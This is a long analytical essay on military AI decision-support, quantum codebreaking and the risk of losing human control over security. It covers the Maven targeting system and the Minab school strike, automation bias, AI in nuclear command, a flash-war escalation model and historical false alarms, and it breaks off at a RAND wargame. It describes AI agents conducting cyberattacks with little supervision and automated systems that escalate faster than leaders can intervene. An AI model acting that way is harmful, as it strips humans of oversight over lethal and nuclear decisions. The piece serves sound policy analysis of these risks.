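# AI-driven military automation, quantum decryption and the risk of losing human control over security

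## The claim and what is needed to judge it

Armed forces are automating more of their decisions, AI systems can carry out parts of a cyberattack by themselves, and quantum computers may one day break much of the encryption that governments and militaries use. Each development has its own specialists and literature, but some strategists, officials and foresight analysts now discuss them together. They fear that the combination could produce a crisis, at worst between nuclear-armed states, that the people in charge cannot manage. Those people would lose human control, which is the ability to understand what their systems are doing, to decide in time, and to stop or reverse those actions.

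The argument usually comes in fragments. Put in order, it has five premises, the last of which is also its conclusion:

1. Military decisions are moving to machine speed.
2. AI agents can attack computer networks with little supervision.
3. An adversary can break, or will be able to break, the encryption that keeps military systems secret and proves that their messages are genuine.
4. These developments reinforce one another.
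5. So leaders could lose control of a crisis.

The premise about machine speed covers two kinds of system. A decision-support system sorts data and recommends targets or actions, while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. Automation itself is not new. Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that many parts of the nuclear infrastructure have run automatically since the 1960s. Testing the premise requires knowing how much time the person who signs off still has, and whether that person can realistically refuse.

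An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In a cyberattack, it might scan a network, find a flaw, write code to exploit it and move on to the next machine. Breaking into a practice network is weaker evidence of an agent's ability than breaking into a live, actively defended one. Both are weaker evidence if a human operator picked the target and helped the agent whenever it got stuck.

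Judging the claim about encryption requires knowing whether anyone has a method that works against keys of the size now in use, and whether the military link in question still relies on encryption that the method can break. If the method exists but the link doesn't rely on that encryption, the link is safe from it.

The claim is a single argument only if the three developments reinforce each other. Otherwise, governments can treat them as separate problems and keep people in the decision, defend the networks and replace the encryption. Establishing reinforcement requires showing a chain in which one development makes another worse. For example, an attacker forges a credential and feeds false data to an automated defence, which reacts before anyone has time to doubt the data. One development could also limit another, since a commander who no longer trusts the data links might switch the automation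 off.

The conclusion is only that humans could lose control over security, which is easier to support than a claim that they will. It also does not depend on every premise. Fast automation alone might make leaders lose control of a crisis even if no one ever builds a codebreaking machine, so setbacks or progress in quantum computing would not be enough to refute or prove the conclusion.

### Speed, understanding, stopping

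Commanders can lose control when events move too fast for them to decide, even if they have a way to override the system. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, told CBS in 2023 that the speed of AI would make it "problematical in crisis situations", as Fortune (2023) reported. An essay from the Hoover Institution on Kissinger's late work explains that a state can build a human override into its AI defences, but waiting for the human slows the response, and that delay is a weakness against an enemy whose systems run at machine speed.

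Human control can fail because people don't understand a system well enough to check what they approve. In the best-known case, from 1983, a person rejected the system's output. The Soviet early-warning system Oko reported an incoming American nuclear attack, and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it had malfunctioned. Horowitz worries that a future officer in Petrov's position, using an AI warning system with a good reputation, may have automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output and stop looking for its errors. There would also be little basis for that trust, because there is no large record of real nuclear attacks and developers would have to train the system on simulated ones.

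Human control can also fail when nobody can stop what has started. A nuclear command system consists of the sensors, communications, procedures and people through which leaders detect an attack and order or withhold nuclear use. An enemy might destroy it early, so some states have considered pre-delegation, in which leaders authorise a lower command or a machine in advance to act if nobody can reach them in time. The standard example is the Soviet Perimeter system, though accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In most accounts, as Horowitz summarises them, if the system detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order. By then, the people with the authority to call off the launch would be dead or out of contact.

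A remedy for one of these failures may do nothing for another. For example, ten extra minutes to decide won't help an officer who cannot tell a good recommendation from a bad one, and an off switch is useless if nobody sees a reason to use it.

### What is at stake between nuclear powers

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state gains by striking first in a crisis or by racing to build up its forces. It rests largely on second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive an enemy's attack and could still retaliate. A government that is sure of these forces can wait rather than strike first. Horowitz adds that war can still happen under strategic stability, but only if some government deliberately chooses it. Stability is meant to exclude a war that starts because nobody caught a warning system's error.

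Human control and strategic stability are different things, and either can fail without the other. A government in full command of its forces may still decide to strike first, for example because it fears that the enemy has located its missile submarines and will soon destroy them. A cyberattack may also spread far beyond what its makers intended without giving any nuclear power a reason to launch.

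Scholars disagree about how far new technology has already damaged stability. The *Introduction* to a roundtable on emerging technologies in the *Texas National Security Review* argues that the old assumptions of rationality and deterrence no longer apply. Horowitz is much more cautious, writing in the same journal that AI has barely entered the nuclear field and that there is not yet enough evidence for an empirical assessment. Based on what the two pieces present, Horowitz's position is better supported.

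### What encryption does

Two parties who already share a secret key can use symmetric encryption, such as AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard). The sender scrambles a message with the key and the receiver unscrambles it with the same key. This is fast, but the parties first need a way to get the key to both ends without anyone copying it on the way.

Public-key cryptography solves that problem. It lets parties with no shared secret agree on keys and sign messages. Each party generates two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. In RSA, which carries the initials of its inventors Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, the public key contains a number N that the owner made by multiplying two large prime numbers:

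N = p × q

Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message to the owner, but decrypting it takes the private key, which the owner computed from p and q. Multiplying the primes is easy, but recovering them from N takes so much computation that no publicly known method lets ordinary computers do it when N is 2,048 binary digits long, a common size. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a different mathematical problem that is also easy to compute in one direction and hard to reverse. A typical secure connection uses public-key methods to agree on a fresh secret key, then symmetric encryption for the traffic.

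A digital signature is a mathematical proof that a message or piece of software came from the holder of a particular private key and that nobody altered it. The sender computes the signature from the message and the private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed.

"Breaking encryption" can mean reading secrets or forging digital signatures. An adversary who can forge signatures can pass off false orders or malicious software as genuine wherever a signature is the only safeguard. Spies can collect encrypted traffic today and read it once they have the means, which is known as "harvest now, decrypt later". A forged signature, however, works against a live system only if the system still accepts the vulnerable signature method on the day of the attack.

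The planned replacement is post-quantum cryptography, a set of public-key methods that run on ordinary computers and are designed to resist quantum computers as well. Quantum key distribution, by contrast, needs quantum hardware because it uses quantum effects to send keys. *Artificial intelligence, quantum and cybersecurity by 2040*, from the EU institutions' joint foresight project ESPAS, treats post-quantum cryptography as the default for most systems because it is software and cheaper, and reserves quantum key distribution for uses that demand especially high assurance.

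### Quantum codebreaking, AI codebreaking and quantum AI

Cryptanalysis means finding ways to defeat encryption or digital signatures without being given the key. Quantum computers and AI both come up in discussions of it, and writers often conflate things that have little in common.

A codebreaking quantum computer is one large and reliable enough to break deployed public-key cryptography; specialists call it "cryptographically relevant". It would run Shor's algorithm, a known procedure for recovering private keys from public ones. Krelina (2025), in *Military and Security Dimensions of Quantum Technologies*, a primer from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that this gives the threat a well-defined technical foundation, which many emerging risks lack. The machine would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, including the digital signatures that use them.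 AES would be weakened much less, and longer keys restore its security margin. Nobody knows when someone will build such a machine, although it is already clear which algorithms need replacing.

Judging reports of progress also requires distinguishing physical qubits from logical ones. Physical qubits are the error-prone hardware units of a quantum computer. Engineers use error correction to build one reliable logical qubit from many physical ones, and codebreaking needs logical qubits in large numbers. Even official papers contain errors on this point. ESPAS credits China with a processor of 105 "logical" qubits in March 2025, but the processor, Zuchongzhi 3.0, has 105 physical qubits. The claim is also hard to reconcile with ESPAS's own statement that the most capable machines have about 1,200 physical qubits and would need most of them for error correction.

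An AI system that finds weaknesses in encryption can run on ordinary hardware, without a quantum computer. It searches for faults in the mathematics of an encryption method or in the software that implements it, such as a key that is not random enough or a check that a programmer forgot. No one can list in advance which methods will turn out to be faulty. Post-quantum methods are designed to resist quantum computers, but their software can still contain ordinary bugs.

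AI on quantum hardware is a third matter. Researchers hope that quantum processors will speed up machine learning, for instance in sorting intelligence data, but Krelina describes the field as still largely experimental. Training or running a model faster does not by itself break encryption. ESPAS expects quantum-assisted AI to help with cryptanalysis one day, which would link all three matters, but the machines this would require do not yet exist.

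### Who has made the combined argument

Comparisons between quantum computers and nuclear weapons go back at least to 2014, when an article in *China National Defence News*, which Krelina quotes, likened an army without quantum computers to a blind man fighting a sighted one. The article's claim was about advantage in war and did not address losing control.

The control argument comes mainly from *The Age of AI* (2021), by Kissinger, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. Its discussion of security contains all three failures. According to the passages in Gizmodo's *AI Could be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, an AI that flies an aircraft or scans for targets follows a logic that an adversary may be unable to read, and even its owners may not know exactly what it will do. Gardels's review for Noema magazine, *The Age Of AI Scrambles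 Strategy*, highlights the book's remedies, which are to keep AIs that outpace human decision-makers from taking irreversible actions, lengthen decision time in a crisis, and protect nuclear command and early warning from cyberattack. Gardels's account of the argument does not include codebreaking or AI agents that run cyberattacks.

The Hoover Institution essay supplies some of the missing links between AI and cyber weapons. A cyber weapon works only as long as its target does not know about it, so states hide what they have and cannot measure one another's strength. A government that fears a disabling cyberattack may then prefer to act first. Reliance on AI spreads similarly, because each side automates in response to what it believes the other has automated. These are real mechanisms, but the essay supports them only with reasoning and gives no case in which they have operated.

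NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Quantum Computing and Artificial Intelligence Expected to Revolutionize ISR* (2022) adds quantum technology to the account, opening with an imagined crisis. ISR stands for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. In the scenario, intelligence indicates that China is about to fully integrate "quantum-enhanced AI" into its nuclear command and targeting systems. Cyberattacks that seem to come from Macau and Vladivostok hit American and NATO missile defences in South Korea, Alaska and Romania. Washington raises its alert level, and the president calls an emergency meeting of the alliance.

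The article contains nearly every element of the claim but barely connects them. The quantum part is about AI running on quantum hardware. Codebreaking appears separately, in a muddled passage that says "quantum cryptoanalysis" prevents interception, although cryptanalysis means codebreaking. The article also says quantum technology is decades from maturity, and predicts that AI and quantum technology will strengthen deterrence if NATO masters them.

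The two recent surveys are broader and more measured. Krelina's primer treats codebreaking mainly as a shift in intelligence gathering, in which the first state to achieve it could covertly read the communications of those that lag behind. On nuclear stability, the primer says more about quantum sensors that might find submarines than about broken codes. ESPAS lists the loss of human control over very capable AI, the use of these technologies in warfare, and quantum decryption as risks, but does not explain how they would combine to escalate a crisis. Of the five premises, reinforcement has received the least work, although the whole argument depends on it.

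### The sceptical replies

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) argues that commercial AI succeeds under orderly institutional conditions that war may not provide, so ambitious military automation tends to disappoint.

The military historian Trevor Dupuy and the analyst Stephen Biddle, both cited in the Hoover Institution essay, doubt that technology decides wars and think doctrine and tactics count for more than equipment. Napoleon's army, for example, advanced on Moscow at about 14 kilometres a day in 1812, while Hitler's armoured forces advanced at about 10 in 1941.

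Horowitz argues that the danger depends on how confident a state is in its second-strike forces, because a state that trusts its ability to retaliate has little reason to hand risky decisions to a machine.

Krelina expects quantum technologies to improve existing military systems rather than create new classes of weapon, and criticizes current debates for often relying on speculative projections.

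Kissinger and his co-authors are less pessimistic than their reputation suggests. Major Donald Williams Jr., who reviewed their book for Air University Press, says they believe AI will remain under human control, as other technologies have.

These replies address different concerns. Dupuy and Biddle write about who wins wars, but a crisis can get out of control whoever would have won. Horowitz himself warns that the less confident a state is in its second-strike forces, the more likely it is to integrate AI in dangerous ways. Lindsay's objection is serious for anyone who expects military AI to work as advertised, but it is weaker against the fear about understanding, because officers can trust a system that works badly. Horowitz describes early "hype periods" when users believe a technology is more effective than it is. In those periods, adopting a disappointing system is more dangerous than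 going without it.

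## How armed forces automate decisions, and what people still decide

The best-documented case of faster military decisions is the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system. American forces used it throughout the 38-day air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The data company Palantir now builds the system, which puts imagery, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly forces on a single map.

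A Pentagon official put the number of Maven users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, as Harper reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). In March, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a permanent programme with stable funding, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). The Marine Corps expanded its own Maven licences on 1 October, as Vincent reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (2026).

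### From sensor to strike

Before an armed force hits a target, it has to detect something, identify it, rank it against other targets and approve the attack. Afterwards it assesses the damage and often starts again. Militaries call this sequence the kill chain.

Maven does a larger share of the work in detection than in any other step. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Computer-vision models scan live satellite and drone imagery and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Much of this is work that nobody used to do. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones collected footage that no analyst ever watched. An executive at the satellite company Maxar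 told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery.

Human analysts are still responsible for confirming the software's labels. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility, while human analysts were correct 84% of the time. CSIS says Maven has improved dramatically since 2024 but gives no newer accuracy figure.

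At the ranking stage, Maven can list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and order them by importance. It then proposes which aircraft and munitions to use, comparing distance, fuel and time to strike. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, summarise intelligence reports and draft possible courses of action. Until 2026 the model was Anthropic's Claude, but the Pentagon moved to remove it after Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, says this stage once took hours and staff had to move information by hand between eight or nine systems.

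A person then approves the strike. Palantir says its software does not make lethal decisions, and Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, says people keep the final authority. The time for approval depends on the target. For fixed sites, Central Command's staff keep a database of thousands of potential targets and separate "no-strike" lists of schools, hospitals and other protected places. According to Hvylya, specialists match weapons to targets, and planners usually write orders about two days ahead. Former officials interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) say human reviewers also check each fixed target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. There is no time for such a review when the target is a missile launcher that may drive away in ten minutes.

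After the attack, users watch the results through the same sensor feeds. Maven can also process the damage reports and, within minutes, produce a new target list for the next round of decisions, as Klare writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

Automation can save a lot of staff time. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people at the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the output of a targeting cell that had employed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The director of the Pentagon's mapping agency has said that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. If 20 people did nothing but review recommendations at that rate, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's attention. The two figures come from different settings, so the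 calculation does not describe a real day's work, but it shows how human review becomes the bottleneck once software does the rest.

Nearly all of these speed figures come from the Pentagon, Palantir or people who worked on the project. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, which is roughly consistent with CSIS's count of 300 to 500 a day after the third week. Neither count measures how many of the targets were correct. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

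### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Other counts reach about 175.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. For years, satellite images had shown a playground at the school, and walls and separate entrances dividing it from the base. An intelligence analyst noticed some of the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The database continued to list the site as a military facility.

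Several checks might still have caught the error. Human Rights Watch (2026) explains that US forces had come to rely on multiple intelligence sources, civilian-protection teams that advise on a target's surroundings, and confirmation that a target is lawful before anyone approves a strike. But the Pentagon had cut the civilian-protection teams, and none of their members reviewed the site. The administration had also demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which left staff less time to finalise the targets.

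Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation also cite overreliance on AI. Some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which relays an investigation by Bloomberg. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence.

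Albergotti's sources gave a different account in March, blaming human analysts for missing public information about the school and arguing that AI would probably not have made the same mistake. The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the officials' complaint about AI concerns a later stage, when someone might have checked the target again. The original error was a stale entry that people had failed to correct, and no published reporting shows that software picked the school.

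That complaint rests on unnamed officials. In October 2026 the Pentagon planned to hold back its report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. If the officials are right, human control failed because the reviewers did not know what the software had and had not checked. Reviewers normally have a day or two to check a fixed target. The rush made the problem worse, but it came from a political order for a massive opening strike, not from an enemy's machines.

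### Israeli targeting and Ukrainian drones

*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, points out that software of this kind is not new in American or Israeli forces. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, said in 2023 that one system had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, whereas analysts had once produced 50 a year.

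In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, citing interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew that about one in ten of the system's identifications was wrong. The army denied this and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. It said that analysts examine every target independently. The records that could settle the dispute are secret.

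The Israeli army also uses commercial AI. Its use of models from Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times the level before the Hamas attack of October 2023, the Associated Press reported in February 2025. The army used the models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, among other tasks. A mistranslation could reach a targeting officer as an ordinary intelligence report, with no sign that a machine had done the translation.

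In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a small attack drone and its pilot in the last stretch of the flight. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the video feed and the drone steers itself the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

A person chose the target for a drone of this kind, so it is not an autonomous weapon in the strict sense. But if jamming has cut the link, the pilot loses control a few seconds earlier than with a working radio, and cannot call the drone off if a civilian car drives into view.

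Letting the drone choose its own target is harder. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian developer at the company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. This poor performance limits full autonomy in practice for now, but money is going into improving it. The Pentagon's budget for fiscal year 2026 included its first dedicated line for AI and autonomy, worth $13.4 billion, of which $9.4 billion was for unmanned aircraft.

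### Why people accept a machine's advice

The overreliance that the Minab officials described is a form of automation bias. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The experimenters also varied how competent they said the adviser was.

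People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little skill overestimate how much they have. Willingness to follow the AI also depended on the difficulty of the task, general trust in AI and how the adviser was described.

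The participants were members of the public looking at pictures, with no lives at stake and no commander waiting. Trained officers might do better, or they might do worse under pressure. If the pattern holds among soldiers, a short introductory course could be a risky amount of training. Maven's user base doubled in about eight months, which means many current users are new to it.

Accidents provide evidence about automation bias in soldiers. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A 2024 study by Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita at Georgetown University compared the Patriot with Aegis, the Navy's ship-based air-defence system. It found that the Army had encouraged its crews to rely on automation, while the Navy kept people more closely involved. If that is right, automation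 bias depends partly on training and doctrine, which armed forces can change.

People also make fatal mistakes when a machine gives them correct information. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

Stanley argues for automation in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, saying that people and machines both make mistakes when working alone and that each can check the other. The Minab strike gives his argument some support, because software that compared old and new satellite images, or searched the internet, might have found the school. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar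 with the function told Bloomberg that it had already found some.

Software gives commanders more time to think only if they don't use the time it saves on more targets. In Iran, staff cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. The administration used the extra capacity for a first day of strikes that CSIS considers ten times larger than would have been possible before Maven. The same software could have supported a slower campaign with longer reviews.

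### The nuclear command system

A nuclear-armed state that detects incoming missiles may have less than half an hour before they hit. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take 15 or less. The table below gives rough estimates, in minutes, for the United States. They are in line with those published by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who spent decades studying launch procedures, many of which are secret.

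| Stage | What happens | Approximate time | What AI does or might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Infrared satellites detect the missiles' exhaust; radars track them later | 1 minute to first detection | Might pick out launches more reliably |
| Assessment | Warning crews judge whether the attack is real | 3 minutes | Might compare sensors and flag false alarms |
| Decision | The president consults advisers and chooses | As little as 6 minutes | Might summarise intelligence and compare options |
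| Order | Crews check that the order is genuine and launch | 5 minutes for land-based missiles, 15 for submarines | No known use of modern AI; Russia's older Perimeter system automates part of this stage |

Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs about having six minutes to respond to "a blip on a radar scope". That deadline applies only if a government wants to launch before the enemy's warheads land. A government that trusts its submarines to survive can wait until warheads explode or the alarm proves false. Shanahan notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that leaders may have days or weeks in other crises.

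Some states have considered automating the last stage. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, Russia reportedly still maintains Perimeter and is developing Poseidon, an unmanned underwater vehicle with a nuclear warhead. North Korea declared in 2022 that if an attack endangered its nuclear command system, a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately". This may show an interest in full automation, according to the essay. But the declaration does not specify who or what would launch, so it could equally mean that officers would be authorised in advance to do so.

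Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people must keep control of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who ran Project Maven in its early years, considers this the easier part of the problem, since a state can forbid a machine to launch. In *Arms Control Today*, he argues that such a ban would do little about AI's influence on what leaders believe when they make the decision.

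Shanahan describes several ways this could happen. Within the nuclear command system, an error in one AI model could spread to others that depend on its output. AI in neighbouring systems, such as intelligence sensors and conventional weapons, could influence nuclear decisions without leaders knowing. Language models used further from nuclear command might do the same. For example, a model summarising a thousand intelligence reports might wrongly present a routine exercise as a mobilisation. An analyst could then put that conclusion in an assessment, a planner could build on the assessment, and the president could hear only that the enemy is mobilising. Shanahan also expects armed forces to adopt AI agents, whose actions would be harder to predict and restrict.

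The size of the system makes these paths hard to trace. The US Air Force has more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications systems, and the Modern War Institute cites an estimate of more than 250 for the United States as a whole. Many ordinary military networks feed into them. A president could personally make every nuclear decision and still be unable to tell which of the facts they relied on came from a model.

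Shanahan warns of a risk but cites no case in which AI has misled a nuclear decision-maker, and he writes that some of the effects may differ little from those of older technology. Minab shows that the mechanism is plausible in conventional war, where a stale database entry passed through several people's hands and through software that some users expected to catch it. A nuclear decision would receive far more scrutiny, but possibly in far less time.

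He also wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. Yet in the same article he quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", while people kept authority. The two statements are consistent only if "directly" and "formal" exclude much of the software used to prepare decisions, which is the software that worries Shanahan.

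AI could also make this system safer. Shanahan accepts that it might improve early warning, help track adversary forces more consistently and make warheads safer and more secure. Faster assessment could also leave more time for the decision. If software cut the three minutes of assessment to almost nothing, a president with six minutes to decide would have almost nine. This would help most in a false alarm, provided the software identified it correctly. If the software classified the false alarm as an attack, the president would have almost three more minutes to consider a warning that the crews had barely examined.

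## How automated forces could escalate faster than leaders can respond

The procedures described so far still involve a person, even if a hurried one. In a "flash war", two automated forces would react to each other repeatedly before either government knew why they were fighting. One mistaken shot could start a war that neither government wanted, with each side's systems treating the other's reply as a new attack.

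Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is the best-known proponent of this idea. He compares war to the stock market, where programs trade within milliseconds and prices sometimes collapse before anyone can step in. As he wrote in Foreign Policy (2018), regulators limit the danger with circuit breakers, which halt trading in a stock when its price moves too quickly, but battlefields have no such fail-safe.

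Governments might build such forces anyway, to keep up with faster opponents. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for the 80,000 Hours podcast, quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States would respond to rivals whose machines made bad decisions but made them faster. Armed forces also keep their software secret, so neither side can test how its systems would interact with the enemy's before a crisis.

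### A simple model

The following model is only illustrative and does not describe any real force. Suppose a mistaken shot starts an exchange. Each side answers with k times the force it last met, a reply comes every t seconds, and leaders step in after T seconds. By then there have been T/t replies, so:

force when leaders step in = starting force × k^(T/t)

If leaders need 10 minutes to step in, they do so after 60 replies when a reply comes every 10 seconds, but after only 10 when a reply takes a minute. The table shows how much the force has multiplied by then.

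| k | A reply every 10 seconds | A reply every minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.002 | 0.35 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | about 300 | 2.6 |
| 1.2 | about 56,000 | 6.2 |

A flash war, in which automated forces escalate faster than leaders can respond, requires both speed and replies that are stronger than the attacks they answer. If each reply is 10% weaker than the attack it answers, faster systems only end the exchange sooner. If each reply is stronger, small differences compound. After 20 replies, the latest is about 7 times as strong as the first attack if each reply is 10% stronger than the attack it answers, and about 38 times as strong if each is 20% stronger.

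The two sides may follow different rules. If one answers each attack with 1.5 times the force it received and the other with 0.6 times, each pair of replies multiplies the force by 0.9 and the fighting dies down. So one government can damp an exchange by restraining its own systems, but it must be willing to answer attacks with less force than it received.

A flash war requires automatic counterattacks on both sides, so many automatic weapons would not create this loop. For example, a ship's defences that shoot down an incoming missile give the enemy's systems nothing new to respond to. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* notes that many drones and other weapons already have fully automated engagement modes, but the danger depends on what the weapons target in those modes.

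The model leaves out the limits on real forces. Starting from a single drone with k = 1.2, the 38th reply would take about 1,000 drones after just over six minutes, and most units would have run out of drones by then. Crews also have to reload, and weapons need time to reach their targets. Ten seconds between replies is plausible for cyberattacks, jamming or gunfire at close range, but not for missiles that take half an hour to arrive.

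The model also leaves out uncertainty about who fired. A system that cannot identify the attacker might hold back, or it might hit a third country. The model ends when leaders step in, but real leaders might fail to reach their units, or might see the damage and decide to keep fighting.

Leaders could even take part in every round. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, wrote a fictional history in which US and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange in the western Pacific. In their account, neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons, and afterwards nobody is completely sure what caused the war. In such a war, k would depend on what people order after reading their software's output.

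### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9% from the day's opening, then recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. The market regulators' joint report traced the crash to an investment fund's program that was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its selling rate by the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

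High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, those firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Together the programs amplified the selling, though none was built to cause a crash.

A safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and their price began to recover. Some individual stocks kept falling for several more minutes because the pause did not cover them. Regulators responded with circuit breakers for single stocks. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania puts the market losses at about $1 trillion. It sees a close parallel between the crash and interacting military AI systems, and wants armed forces to adopt similar safeguards.

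The crash shows that simple programs built by different firms can form an amplifying loop that none of their owners planned, and that a very short pause can break it. But two enemies have no common operator that can halt both sides, as an exchange can halt every trader, and they cannot cancel a missile strike afterwards as an exchange can cancel trades. Very low prices also attract buyers, which helps limit a fall in the market, but no comparable mechanism draws in peacemakers when a battle becomes more violent.

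### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot batteries killed three allied airmen in Iraq, a military example of how an exchange might start. On 23 March 2003, a battery's software misclassified a returning British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The aircraft's identification signal was not working, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

Ten days later, a false missile track led a battery to shoot down the American F/A-18. According to Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, *Army of None*, a commander had ordered the battery to bring its launchers to "ready" as a precaution. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired.

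An incident between the two shootdowns came closer to a loop. On 24 March, an American F-16 pilot's instruments indicated that a radar had locked on to his aircraft, and he fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt, and the exchange ended after that one shot. Both units were on the same side and had common commanders who could sort out the mistake.

These cases show that an automated system can fire, or provoke fire, when nobody intends an attack. Such errors were rare in a campaign of roughly 41,000 coalition sorties, but one would be enough to start a flash war. In 2003, no second automated force was there to fire back, so the errors led to investigations rather than escalation. If the aircraft had belonged to a nuclear-armed rival with automatic counterattack systems, those systems might have fired back.

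### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov rejected a false alarm that reported one American missile launch and then four more. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and ground radar had detected nothing. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflected from high clouds. Political tension made a mistake more likely, since Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month, killing all 269 people aboard.

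Petrov's case is the best historical example of a person restraining the response to a machine's warning. But he had no authority to launch anything. His superiors would have had to believe the warning, and radar would have confirmed or contradicted it within minutes. The common claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war assumes that every later check would have failed.

Rodriguez asks whether an AI system would have been flexible and wise enough to make the same judgement. A system designed to require confirmation from radar would also have waited. If it had been designed to act on satellite warnings alone, it would not have waited, and neither would a human officer who followed that rule. Petrov's advantage was that he could question an assumption that the system's designers had not thought to question.

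### RAND's wargame

No two automated forces have yet fought the kind of battle Scharre describes, so researchers use wargames to study it. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes one run at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. People played governments in a conventional crisis and commanded forces that included autonomous systems.

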